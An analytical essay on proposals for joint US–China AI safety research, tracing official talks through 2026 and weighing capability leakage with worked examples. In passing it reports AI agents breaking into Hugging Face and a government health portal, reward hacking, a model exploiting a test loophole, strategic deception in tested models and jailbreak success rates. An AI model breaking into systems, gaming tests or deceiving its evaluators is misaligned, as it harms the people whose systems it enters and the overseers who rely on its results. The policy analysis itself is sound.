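# Joint US–China AI safety research and the risk of capability leakage

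## What is proposed, and how much the two countries already work together

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence. Scientists in both countries, and lately some officials, have proposed that they work together on making AI systems safe. The proposals range from comparing notes on how to test a system to putting American and Chinese researchers on the same team. The usual objection is capability leakage, meaning that a rival might gain AI ability, or knowledge that leads to it, that it would otherwise have gained later or not at all. The strength of that objection depends a good deal on what the two sides would do together.

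### The terms

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Training adjusts its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot take it back.

Three branches of safety research come up repeatedly. Alignment is research on making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Interpretability is research on what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Evaluation science is research on how to measure reliably what a model can do and how it tends to behave. This is difficult because a poor result may reflect a poorly designed test rather than a weak model.

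People in this debate use "cooperation" to describe both a telephone line between governments and a shared laboratory. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and then pursue them independently. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed that they meant to steer AI towards good uses, but set up no joint effort to do so. Collaboration means that the parties pursue the goal together, as the American and British AI Safety Institutes did when they ran a joint research and testing exercise. Scholars do not agree on these terms, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge, but the distinction is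 useful here because most of what Washington and Beijing have called cooperation on AI is coordination at best.

### Four kinds of proposal

The loosest arrangement proposed is an exchange of best practice, in which each side describes how it tests models or handles accidents and the other takes whatever it finds useful. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, has proposed mutual exchange on incident reporting, model evaluation methods and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. She attached the condition, reported in AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, that China would not accept a passive role in frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

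Parallel work goes a step further. Each country does its own safety research and tells the other about its methods and results, ideally after the two have agreed on which questions to study so that the answers are comparable. Neither needs to handle the other's models or code. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, has suggested something close to this for emergencies, in the form of exercises on AI-related risks that the two countries could run jointly or in parallel. She also suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation and talks about terminology, but called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic.

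Joint testing goes beyond coordination into collaboration. Two teams examine the same model, or run the same test on different models, and work out together what the results mean. The American and British exercise is the obvious precedent, though those two countries are allies. A US–China version would need common test material and a model that both sides could examine, and either could be awkward. Bucknall and colleagues point out that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers involve information that itself matters to national security.

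Joint research by mixed teams is the closest form of cooperation. American and Chinese scientists would choose a problem together, work on the same code, share unfinished results and publish jointly. This is probably what most people picture when they hear "joint safety research", and it gives each side the best view of how the other works.

### What scientists and companies already do

American and Chinese researchers already work together in universities. They write AI papers together more often than researchers from any other pair of countries. Bucknall and colleagues found that the two countries' researchers also collaborate closely in AI safety, where China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and remained first in every later year counted.

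A large majority of the safety papers by American researchers have no foreign co-author, so China leads only among the minority that do. The series ends in 2022 because the authors left out incomplete data for 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't show whether co-authorship has held up since then, through several years of tightening American controls on chips. They do show that individual academics in the two countries have openly done safety research together.

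Companies from the two countries have worked together for longer, mostly outside safety. American firms set up ventures in China to reach customers and hire talent, which helped the Chinese technology industry considerably. Microsoft opened a research laboratory, now known as Microsoft Research Asia, in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team there under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks and that developers everywhere adopted. The episode seems to be both a case of leakage and a case of an American company getting a first-rate result from Chinese talent, which is part of why the argument over joint work is hard to settle by example.

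A third channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings, begun in 2023, at which senior scientists from China, the United States and other countries agree on public statements about AI risk. The statements call for international cooperation, but signing one is only coordination in the sense above, because the scientists still do their own research separately. Saad Siddiqui, one of two lead authors on the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, works at the Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind IDAIS. The paper's authors therefore include people whose job is to make such cooperation happen, though this is no reason to distrust its definitions or counts.

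### Who would take part

The natural candidate on the American side is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and it was the partner in the exercise with the British under that name.

China has no single agency of that kind. Its nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 to represent them in talks with foreign safety institutes. One member is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that does safety research and also trains its own large models. An American team working with it on safety would also be working with a model developer, and could not easily keep the two roles separate. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that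 advises on AI safety and publishes the AI Safety China newsletter, works at the edge of this official network and often serves as a go-between.

None of these bodies has a settled role in the official talks, which diplomats and trade officials have conducted so far. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster Voice of America that even a channel for reporting accidents would probably need dedicated technical staff, possibly based in the existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

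### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

By the end of their summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other of accidents and to keep humans in charge of certain weapons, but they had not agreed to any joint research. An American minister has said that he expects the two sides to compare testing practices.

AI first reached the agenda of a US–China summit in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in California. The two governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led Beijing's delegation, supported by the agencies that usually handle technical questions of AI governance. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led Washington's delegation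 and brought officials who specialised in AI safety and critical technologies. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing wanted another way to steady the relationship, much as climate talks had once done, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about export controls on chips. The meeting produced no joint statement or project.

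When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Accounts of this statement tend to overstate it. Bucknall and colleagues say the two sides also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, which goes well beyond the sentence that Geopolitechs quotes from the White House. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao Qian at Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines.

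Formal discussion of AI risk then stopped for about two years. Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 revived the prospect of talks. Four days after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had issued no similar statement, and Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a country one was competing against. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more receptive, but he had in mind a narrow protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminal or terrorist groups.

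Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed the matter on 20 September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their teams' exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, which suggests that economic and trade officials took part. *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞, gives Bessent's own account of the agenda. He hoped the two sides would reach a common understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and non-state actors in cyberspace. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself over many steps. Two months earlier, in July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise.

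Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and each government published its own account of the result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The accounts are otherwise nearly identical, and both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

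In a speech in New York on 10 November 2026, Bessent came closer than any other official has to proposing scientific exchange. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the loosest of the four kinds of proposal, and he framed it as an expectation. Still, it concerns evaluation science and would presumably require people who know how to test models to meet their counterparts. In the same speech, he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

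Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi called on both countries to strengthen "communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and to make sure that AI stays under human control. It does not mention testing practices. The next day, Bessent said in an American television interview that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to armed force in general. But VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, so for now Bessent is the only source for it.

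It is also unclear how much further the American president wants to go. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, while VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the summit, his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

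The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and officials were again preparing it through the trade-talks process, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Specialists who spoke to VOA before the talks had modest hopes. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the two sides could realistically aim to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Others would have considered a first exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices a success. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspected that the September agreement was already close to the most the two countries could achieve together, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

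## The case for joint safety research

Advocates of joint safety research usually begin with the observation that AI risks cross borders, and move quickly from there to a recommendation. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. An accident or misuse of AI in one country can harm the other.
2. Safety research lowers that risk.
3. The rival would not do enough of this research, or not soon enough, on its own.
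4. Working together adds something that publishing papers does not.

The claim about cross-border harm is fairly easy to defend. Most of the disagreement is about how much joint work would add to what each side can already read in the other's papers.

### Harm across borders

Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, point out that a person could use an AI model to engineer a pathogen or attack a hospital network from anywhere. Neither country can therefore protect itself just by making its own models safe. Accidents cross borders too. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express's *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The same thing could presumably happen to a Chinese portal.

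Chinese models pose a risk to Americans partly because of how they spread. Most are open-weight, and roughly 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face now derive from Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. A weakness in an original model may carry over to models adapted from it, wherever they run. Knight and Singer cite American government tests of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. Standard jailbreaks, or tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards, drew harmful responses from its models 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems. DeepSeek has since released newer models, and a Chinese reader might question the comparison because the testers worked for a rival government.

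Xiao (2026) warns in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack. This confusion could be dangerous even if nobody intended harm and the malfunction did little damage. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, makes the same point about agents that accidentally access sensitive infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking.

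This argument gives the United States and China little reason to jointly study harms that are mostly domestic, such as job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots.

### Whether safety research lowers the risk

Knight and Singer compare tests of AI systems to clinical trials and crash tests. The comparison is reasonable, but they argue for the benefit without measuring it. Crash tests save lives because engineers know how to build stronger cars and regulators can keep weak ones off the road. AI developers are not yet in that position. Knight and Singer concede that current safeguards fail against determined attackers while blocking too many legitimate requests.

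Some of the problems may not be fully solvable. Reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in a way its designers did not intend, helped to cause the break-in at Hugging Face. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* cites a paper in which the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models concludes that reward hacking inevitably results from sustained training towards an imperfect objective. The break-in happened during a cybersecurity test, so research meant to measure a danger can itself cause an accident.

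More research also helps only if developers use it. In May 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that in the organisation's own tests of frontier models, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Over the same period, researchers were publishing more safety papers. The premise probably holds in a modest form, since nobody can fix a danger they cannot detect, but if Chinese developers never adopted a joint project's methods, Americans would be about as exposed as before.

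### Whether China would do enough alone

This premise assumes that China cares enough about AI risk to be a serious partner but would still do too little on its own. These assumptions are in tension, because evidence that Chinese scientists are busy with safety research addresses doubts about their sincerity but also weakens the claim that they need American help.

*AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, as suggesting that China's stated concern about AI safety is performative and serves "to make the Americans look bad". The diplomatic record gives him some support. People familiar with the 2024 Geneva talks say in the same article that the Chinese delegation refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips. American diplomats also recall that China broke off climate talks in 2022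 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

Chinese developers' record of publishing safety results is also weak. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results by the time of launch, The Indian Express reports. These figures reflect disclosure more than testing, because companies may have run tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Concordia AI's count is more favorable, with five of ten leading Chinese developers reporting safety results with at least one release over the past year. Both counts can be right, because Concordia's would include a company that published results for one model and nothing for dozens of others.

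The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and official standards use it to cover political control as well. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample test questions that check whether a model's answers identify human rights advocacy as a potential threat to state power. A key body in the drafting of one national standard helped write these questions. An American and a Chinese official could therefore discuss "safety evaluation" at length without realizing that they have different tests in mind.

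Even so, Chinese technical research on AI safety is growing fast. Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in spring 2024, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). By mid-2026 its database showed 50 to 60 a month, up from a couple a month in 2023, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports. Drawing on the latest edition of Concordia's annual report, released on 14 July 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, puts the growth in monthly output at roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. If that figure and the mid-2026 level come from the same count, Chinese researchers were publishing somewhat more than 30 such papers a month in mid-2025.

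Concordia decides which papers count as frontier safety in these figures, and as a go-between it has an interest in the result. A growth rate between two dates ten months apart is also weak evidence of quality, or of whether safety grew faster than AI research in general. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. That range is too wide to show how far behind China is, but it suggests that the gap is not enormous.

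Some of the work is clearly substantial. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 language models in seven areas of severe risk. Knight and Singer report that the lab found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs of strategic deception in several. Work like this takes effort and doesn't embarrass Washington, which counts against Fedasiuk's reading, at least for scientists, though he may still be right about some diplomats.

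China's apparent lack of urgency may also have explanations other than insincerity. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough yet to face the risks that worry American companies, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of very advanced AI but ranked this risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely to happen soon. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously and rejects only the idea that its own progress is the problem.

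A lack of money may limit Chinese safety research more than a lack of belief in it. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes talented people in Beijing who would like to work on safety full-time but have almost nowhere to do it. It estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250–600 million a year on AI safety, while independent Chinese groups have almost no money. State-backed institutions do most of the work in China, and none of the largest has safety as its main purpose. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia's database, comes closest.

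It is plausible that China would do too little safety work alone, and less plausible that it doesn't care about safety. But American co-authors cannot supply much of what is missing. A 2016 Chinese law requires foreign non-profits to register or work through an approved Chinese partner, supervised by the public-security authorities, so American donors cannot simply fund independent researchers. A joint paper also cannot oblige Chinese developers to publish their test results. China's latest AI safety framework, released in September 2026, warns of models that deceive their evaluators but imposes no binding requirements based on a model's capabilities.

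A Chinese advocate could equally ask whether the United States would do enough alone. Colville notes that no comprehensive federal rule requires American companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, and the best-known escapes so far have involved American agents. However, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, exploited a loophole in its test environment, according to the American firm Frontier Security.

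### What joint work adds to published work

American safety research already reaches China without any joint projects. At one presentation described by The Cognitive Revolution, Chinese researchers credited earlier work by Britain's AI Security Institute and by METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, three non-profits that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Many Chinese papers closely parallel Western ones. One large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American discussion of AI safety and reports on it every day.

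Americans pay much less attention to Chinese safety work than the Chinese pay to American work. Labenz complains that no American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at China's premier university. Americans could close much of this gap by translating and reading Chinese papers, which would not reveal any of their own research. Karson Elmgren, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks that if both sides read the same technical papers, they may each respond sensibly without coordinating their rules.

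The main objection to joint research is that open publication provides most of the benefit at less risk. The strength of this objection depends on what joint work is supposed to add beyond publication.

Shared safety measures are one candidate for joint research. If a Chinese safety score partly reflects how well a model avoids political topics, Americans cannot compare it with their own scores. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a national working group on AI safety standards, has called for exploring mutual international recognition of evaluation results. Recognition would require both sides to agree on what a test measures. But they could also agree on a test, run it separately and keep the results to themselves. Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, sees an advantage in withholding results, because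 it is hard to separate data used to monitor safety from information useful for developing AI.

Joint research is more likely than separate research to produce results that both sides trust. If American testers report that a Chinese model is dangerous, Chinese officials who suspect a plot to contain their industry can dismiss the finding. Americans who think Chinese concern about safety is insincere can do the same with a Chinese report. A finding that both teams produced would be harder to dismiss. The International AI Safety Report, a review of published research by more than 100 experts, is a partial substitute. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a well-known Chinese foreign-policy think tank, relied on it in May 2026 to argue that AI risk had become a global issue, according to AI Safety China. Such a review can establish that a danger exists in general, but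 it is less useful when the two governments disagree about a particular model.

Publication also cannot create relationships that would help in a crisis. If an AI agent from one country got into the other's power grid, a scientist who had worked with a counterpart there could call them and judge how far to trust the answer. But the counterpart may have no authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution clearly owns model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China about AI risk, and that China has a similar problem. The counterpart may also not be free to talk. Schaefer expects that China would close itself off after a major security incident, as it did over COVID-19. The Chinese company Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that its model had found, then took it down and said that future findings would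 go through state databases. Regular meetings between experts could build many of the same relationships without a shared project.

The last possible benefit is insight into the other side's systems. Many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests, so people working on the same model would learn more than they could from published papers. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that without some visibility, leaders "will understandably assume the worst" about each other's safety efforts. Yet the companies are unlikely to open their best models to a rival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, a model that had proved unusually good at finding software flaws. An intelligence service would also want this insight from such a project, so the benefit is hard to separate from the risk.

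Daniel Castro, of the think tank ITIF, adds that joint research would reduce duplication. This may be a weak reason in safety work, because a second team that independently reaches the same result is a useful check on the first.

### A technical exchange without a bargain

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, July 2026), Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander avoid many of these difficulties by asking for less. They propose regular meetings at which government experts share how they test models and reduce risks before release. The meetings would start with three dangers: cyberattacks; help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and unreliable output that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would trade anything for the other's cooperation, and export controls, Chinese access to American models and limits on open-weight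 release would stay off the agenda.

Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. They think each government had decided for its own reasons to keep humans in control, and the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Even an exchange that nobody calls a negotiation may need a lot of bargaining over wording and attendance. Still, he gives a good reason to avoid a formal treaty: inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can establish what an algorithm can do.

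The Brookings proposal mostly involves exchanging best practices and working in parallel. It comes closest to joint research when it discusses open-weight models, whose security it describes as an unsolved problem that would benefit from collaboration. It also proposes discussing alignment and techniques for keeping models contained. Knight and Singer propose stricter limits. They would share how to organise a test but not the specific tactics or findings, and they would exclude any approach that requires access to a model's inner workings.

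Chris McGuire wants more pressure on China and more ambitious talks with it. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that even tighter export controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", and that the dialogue should not cover those controls. The Shenzhen summit partly supports his view, because it went ahead despite the new chip restrictions, but that showed only that the two governments would keep talking. McGuire also wants safety agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this turns an exchange into arms control.

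It also comes close to what many people in China fear. According to Thorbecke, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Cai Cuihong, who favours exchanges on testing, cautions against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of talent. Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, traces part of the wariness to the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, which left Chinese officials suspicious of agreements that might keep their country in second place. Some in China also suspect that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain the country's technical secrets, so both sides fear leakage.

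## What capability leakage means and how to weigh it

Capability leakage is what a joint project adds to a rival's abilities or knowledge, beyond what the rival would have had by the same date without it. If a Chinese laboratory's models improve during a joint project with Americans, part of the improvement would have happened anyway, because the laboratory also does its own research, reads other people's papers and hires new staff. That part is not leakage.

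This difference is often easiest to measure in time. If the project gives away a technique in June that the rival would have worked out by October, the leakage is four months. If the rival had already worked it out in May, there is no leakage, even if the Americans believed they were sharing a secret.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that someone would have obtained anyway. They were writing about published AI research and the people who might misuse it, but their reasoning also applies to a rival state. They add that knowledge only helps those who can use it, so the actors who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. China's leading developers are probably near the top of that zone. They could use almost anything an American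 partner showed them, and they would soon find much of it without help. Ready-made code would save them little, but an insight that only a few scientists in the world could have had might help them a great deal.

### Theft, publication and independent discovery

Chinese companies can catch up without joint research. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses them of smuggling chips and of "distillation attacks", in which fraudulent accounts collect an American model's answers so that a Chinese developer can train its own model on them. These gains are not leakage, because cancelling every joint project would not prevent them. But if a visiting researcher on a joint project copies files that no outside hacker could have reached, the whole gain is leakage, because the project made the theft possible. If hackers would have taken the same files a month later, only the month's head start is leakage.

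Ordinary publication limits leakage in a similar way. If the American partners would have published a result anyway, the rival gains only earlier access to it and whatever the paper leaves out.

Independent discovery is harder to account for, because nobody can observe what the rival would have found on its own. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that China's researchers would probably discover most American technical secrets sooner or later. This argument is easy to overuse. Shevlane and Dafoe think scientists should disregard a related excuse, that another group will soon publish the same research. They want researchers to ask instead which decision they would like to see "rolled out across the whole field".

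Defining leakage as the difference a single project makes can hide the combined effect of many projects. If twenty American laboratories each assume that the other nineteen will give a technique away, each can count its own leakage as zero, even though together they give the technique away. A professor deciding about one project may have to take other people's carelessness as given, but a government that sets rules for all twenty laboratories does not, so it should expect to find more leakage in the same project than the professor does.

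### Four risks that can come apart

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. Only two of them involve a gain in AI ability.

Joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and tends to make it both better behaved and more useful. If the two countries improved such a method together, both would have more capable models and the gap between them might not change. The rival's gain would still be leakage, which a government could ignore if it cared only about its lead, but not if it feared dangerous AI in general. Bucknall and colleagues note that this side effect may be a reason not to do the research even alone, in which case the objection is to the research rather than the partner.

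Joint work could also help the rival catch up. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. If the Americans alone had known this, mentioning it during a joint test would have narrowed the gap without moving the frontier. A rival could also narrow the gap by diverting computing power that its partner had supplied for safety experiments.

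Some projects would expose secrets that have nothing to do with how to build AI. For example, researchers need to know a power grid in detail to estimate how much damage an AI could do by hacking it. A Chinese partner who learned the grid's weak points would gain no AI capability, but the Americans would still have good reason to object.

Finally, a hostile partner could use the project to do harm even without learning anything from it. It might build a backdoor, or secret way in, into software that the two sides develop to verify an agreement, and later use it to fake compliance.

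A measure that reduces one of these risks can increase another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. Open development would also give everyone the finished tool, which is harmless if the tool counts chips but less so if it brings out a model's best performance at hacking.

### Leakage compared with what?

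The numbers in this example are invented. An American laboratory knows a way to make training cheaper and joins a project on testing. The project has a 0.2 probability of revealing the technique to a rival that would otherwise find it in four months. The expected loss is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 months of lead.

This figure averages a four-in-five chance that the Americans lose nothing with a one-in-five chance that they lose four months. It assumes that the secret leaks on the first day and that the rival can use it at once. If it leaked after three months, the Americans could lose only one month, and the expected loss would fall to 0.2 months. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) points out that sharing with more actors makes a leak more likely. If five people each had an independent 4.4% chance of giving the technique away, the probability of a leak would be about 0.2. With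 ten people, it would be about 0.36.

The four months assume that the two countries would otherwise do their research separately and in secret. Other assumptions about what would happen without the project give different answers, even if the probability stays at 0.2:

| Without the joint project | The rival has the technique after | Expected leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody researches the subject | 12 months | 2.4 months |
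| Each side researches it in secret | 4 months | 0.8 months |
| The Americans publish their work | 1 month | 0.2 months |

If nobody would otherwise have done the research, the Americans would have lacked the technique too. In that case, the 2.4 months is how much sooner the rival gets the technique, and the American lead doesn't necessarily shrink.

The right baseline for judging leakage is what would have happened without the joint project, and this varies with the topic. A university group working on interpretability would normally publish its results, while a company would normally keep its training methods secret. Assuming that nobody would otherwise do the research makes sense only for projects that neither country would attempt alone. People who disagree about joint research may therefore agree about the project itself but expect different things to happen without it.

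Open publication could also weaken the incentive to race, an effect the table leaves out. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies going through a dangerous stretch of AI development. They finish in 18 months if they race, and in 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. If every company published its capability findings immediately, they would also take 69 months, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its research added. This suggests that leakage could do some good, but the result depends on every company publishing everything immediately, and Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and hold things back. An occasional one-way leak would probably not have this effect.

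### The safety gain needs the same discount

A joint project may deserve only part of the credit for a safety method that the rival adopts, because the rival might soon have found the method anyway. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe apply counterfactual possession to defenders as well as attackers.

Suppose the project has a 50% chance of getting the rival to adopt a safety method four months earlier than it otherwise would. The expected gain is two months of earlier protection. If the Americans would have published the method after one month anyway, and the rival would have adopted it then, the expected gain falls to half a month.

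The safety method and the training technique need not take equally long to reach the rival without the project. American researchers publish a good deal of safety work, while companies guard their training methods. If the safety method would have reached the rival in one month and the training technique in four, the project brings protection forward by half a month and shortens the lead by 0.8 months. This combination seems fairly realistic, and it weakens the case for joint work.

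The opposite is possible too. Chinese developers spend heavily on capability, while independent safety researchers in China have little money. If the rival would find the training technique in one month but the safety method only after a year, the project shortens the lead by 0.2 months and brings protection six months earlier. Much therefore depends on which of the two the rival would take longer to find on its own, and this probably varies by technique.

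### What a month of lead costs

Comparing a month of lead with a month of protection requires a judgment about how much reduction in shared risk would make up for a lost month of lead.

Gan's model includes a similar quantity called a hurdle, which is the reduction in cumulative hazard that would make a company accept one more month of delay. Cumulative hazard adds up the danger of catastrophe over a period, and for small values it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe. In Gan's baseline, the hurdle for a racing company is 0.083 per month. Ordinary impatience and each company's bearing only part of the danger it creates account for 0.0075 of this. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for the rest.

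Neither figure estimates what anyone would really give up for a month of lead. Gan chose in advance how fast the companies would race and set the strength of the contest to match, and 0.083 follows from that choice. Also, the model describes companies delaying their own work, whereas leakage speeds up a rival, which may itself add danger. Still, the two figures can serve as a high and a low value for a month of lead.

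Suppose the joint project lowers cumulative hazard by 0.02, after allowing for what the rival would have learned anyway. At the low value for a month of lead, losing 0.8 months adds 0.006 to the hazard, so the project is clearly worthwhile. At the high value, the same loss adds about 0.066, more than three times the benefit. Halving the probability of a leak would not change either conclusion. In this example, the result depends on how much it matters to be ahead, and safety researchers have no special expertise on that.

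### Twenty-five percent safer, two percent more capable

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, offers a simpler test: exchanges should lean heavily towards techniques that improve safety more than capability. Using made-up percentages, he writes that if an intervention made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

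The principle is sensible, but the percentages are hard to turn into measurements. In American tests, a jailbreak drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time. A technique that cut this by a quarter, to about 70%, could fairly be said to make the model 25% safer. Yet if each attempt were independent, someone who tried five times would still have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting accidental failures in a hospital by a quarter would be worth much more, because nobody there is trying repeatedly to cause one.

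Saying that a model has become 2% more capable is no clearer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites figures that put the top American model 9.3% ahead of its closest Chinese rival at the start of 2024, but only 1.7% ahead by February 2025, when a 2% gain on that measure would have exceeded the whole gap. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 at the end of 2024. These figures are old, but they show that the same percentage can be trivial or decisive depending on the test and the date.

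Safety and capability also overlap, so the same improvement may count as both a safety benefit and a leakage risk. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* notes that safety research also makes AI systems more reliable. For example, a model that follows instructions more consistently is less likely to delete the wrong files but also more useful to an army.

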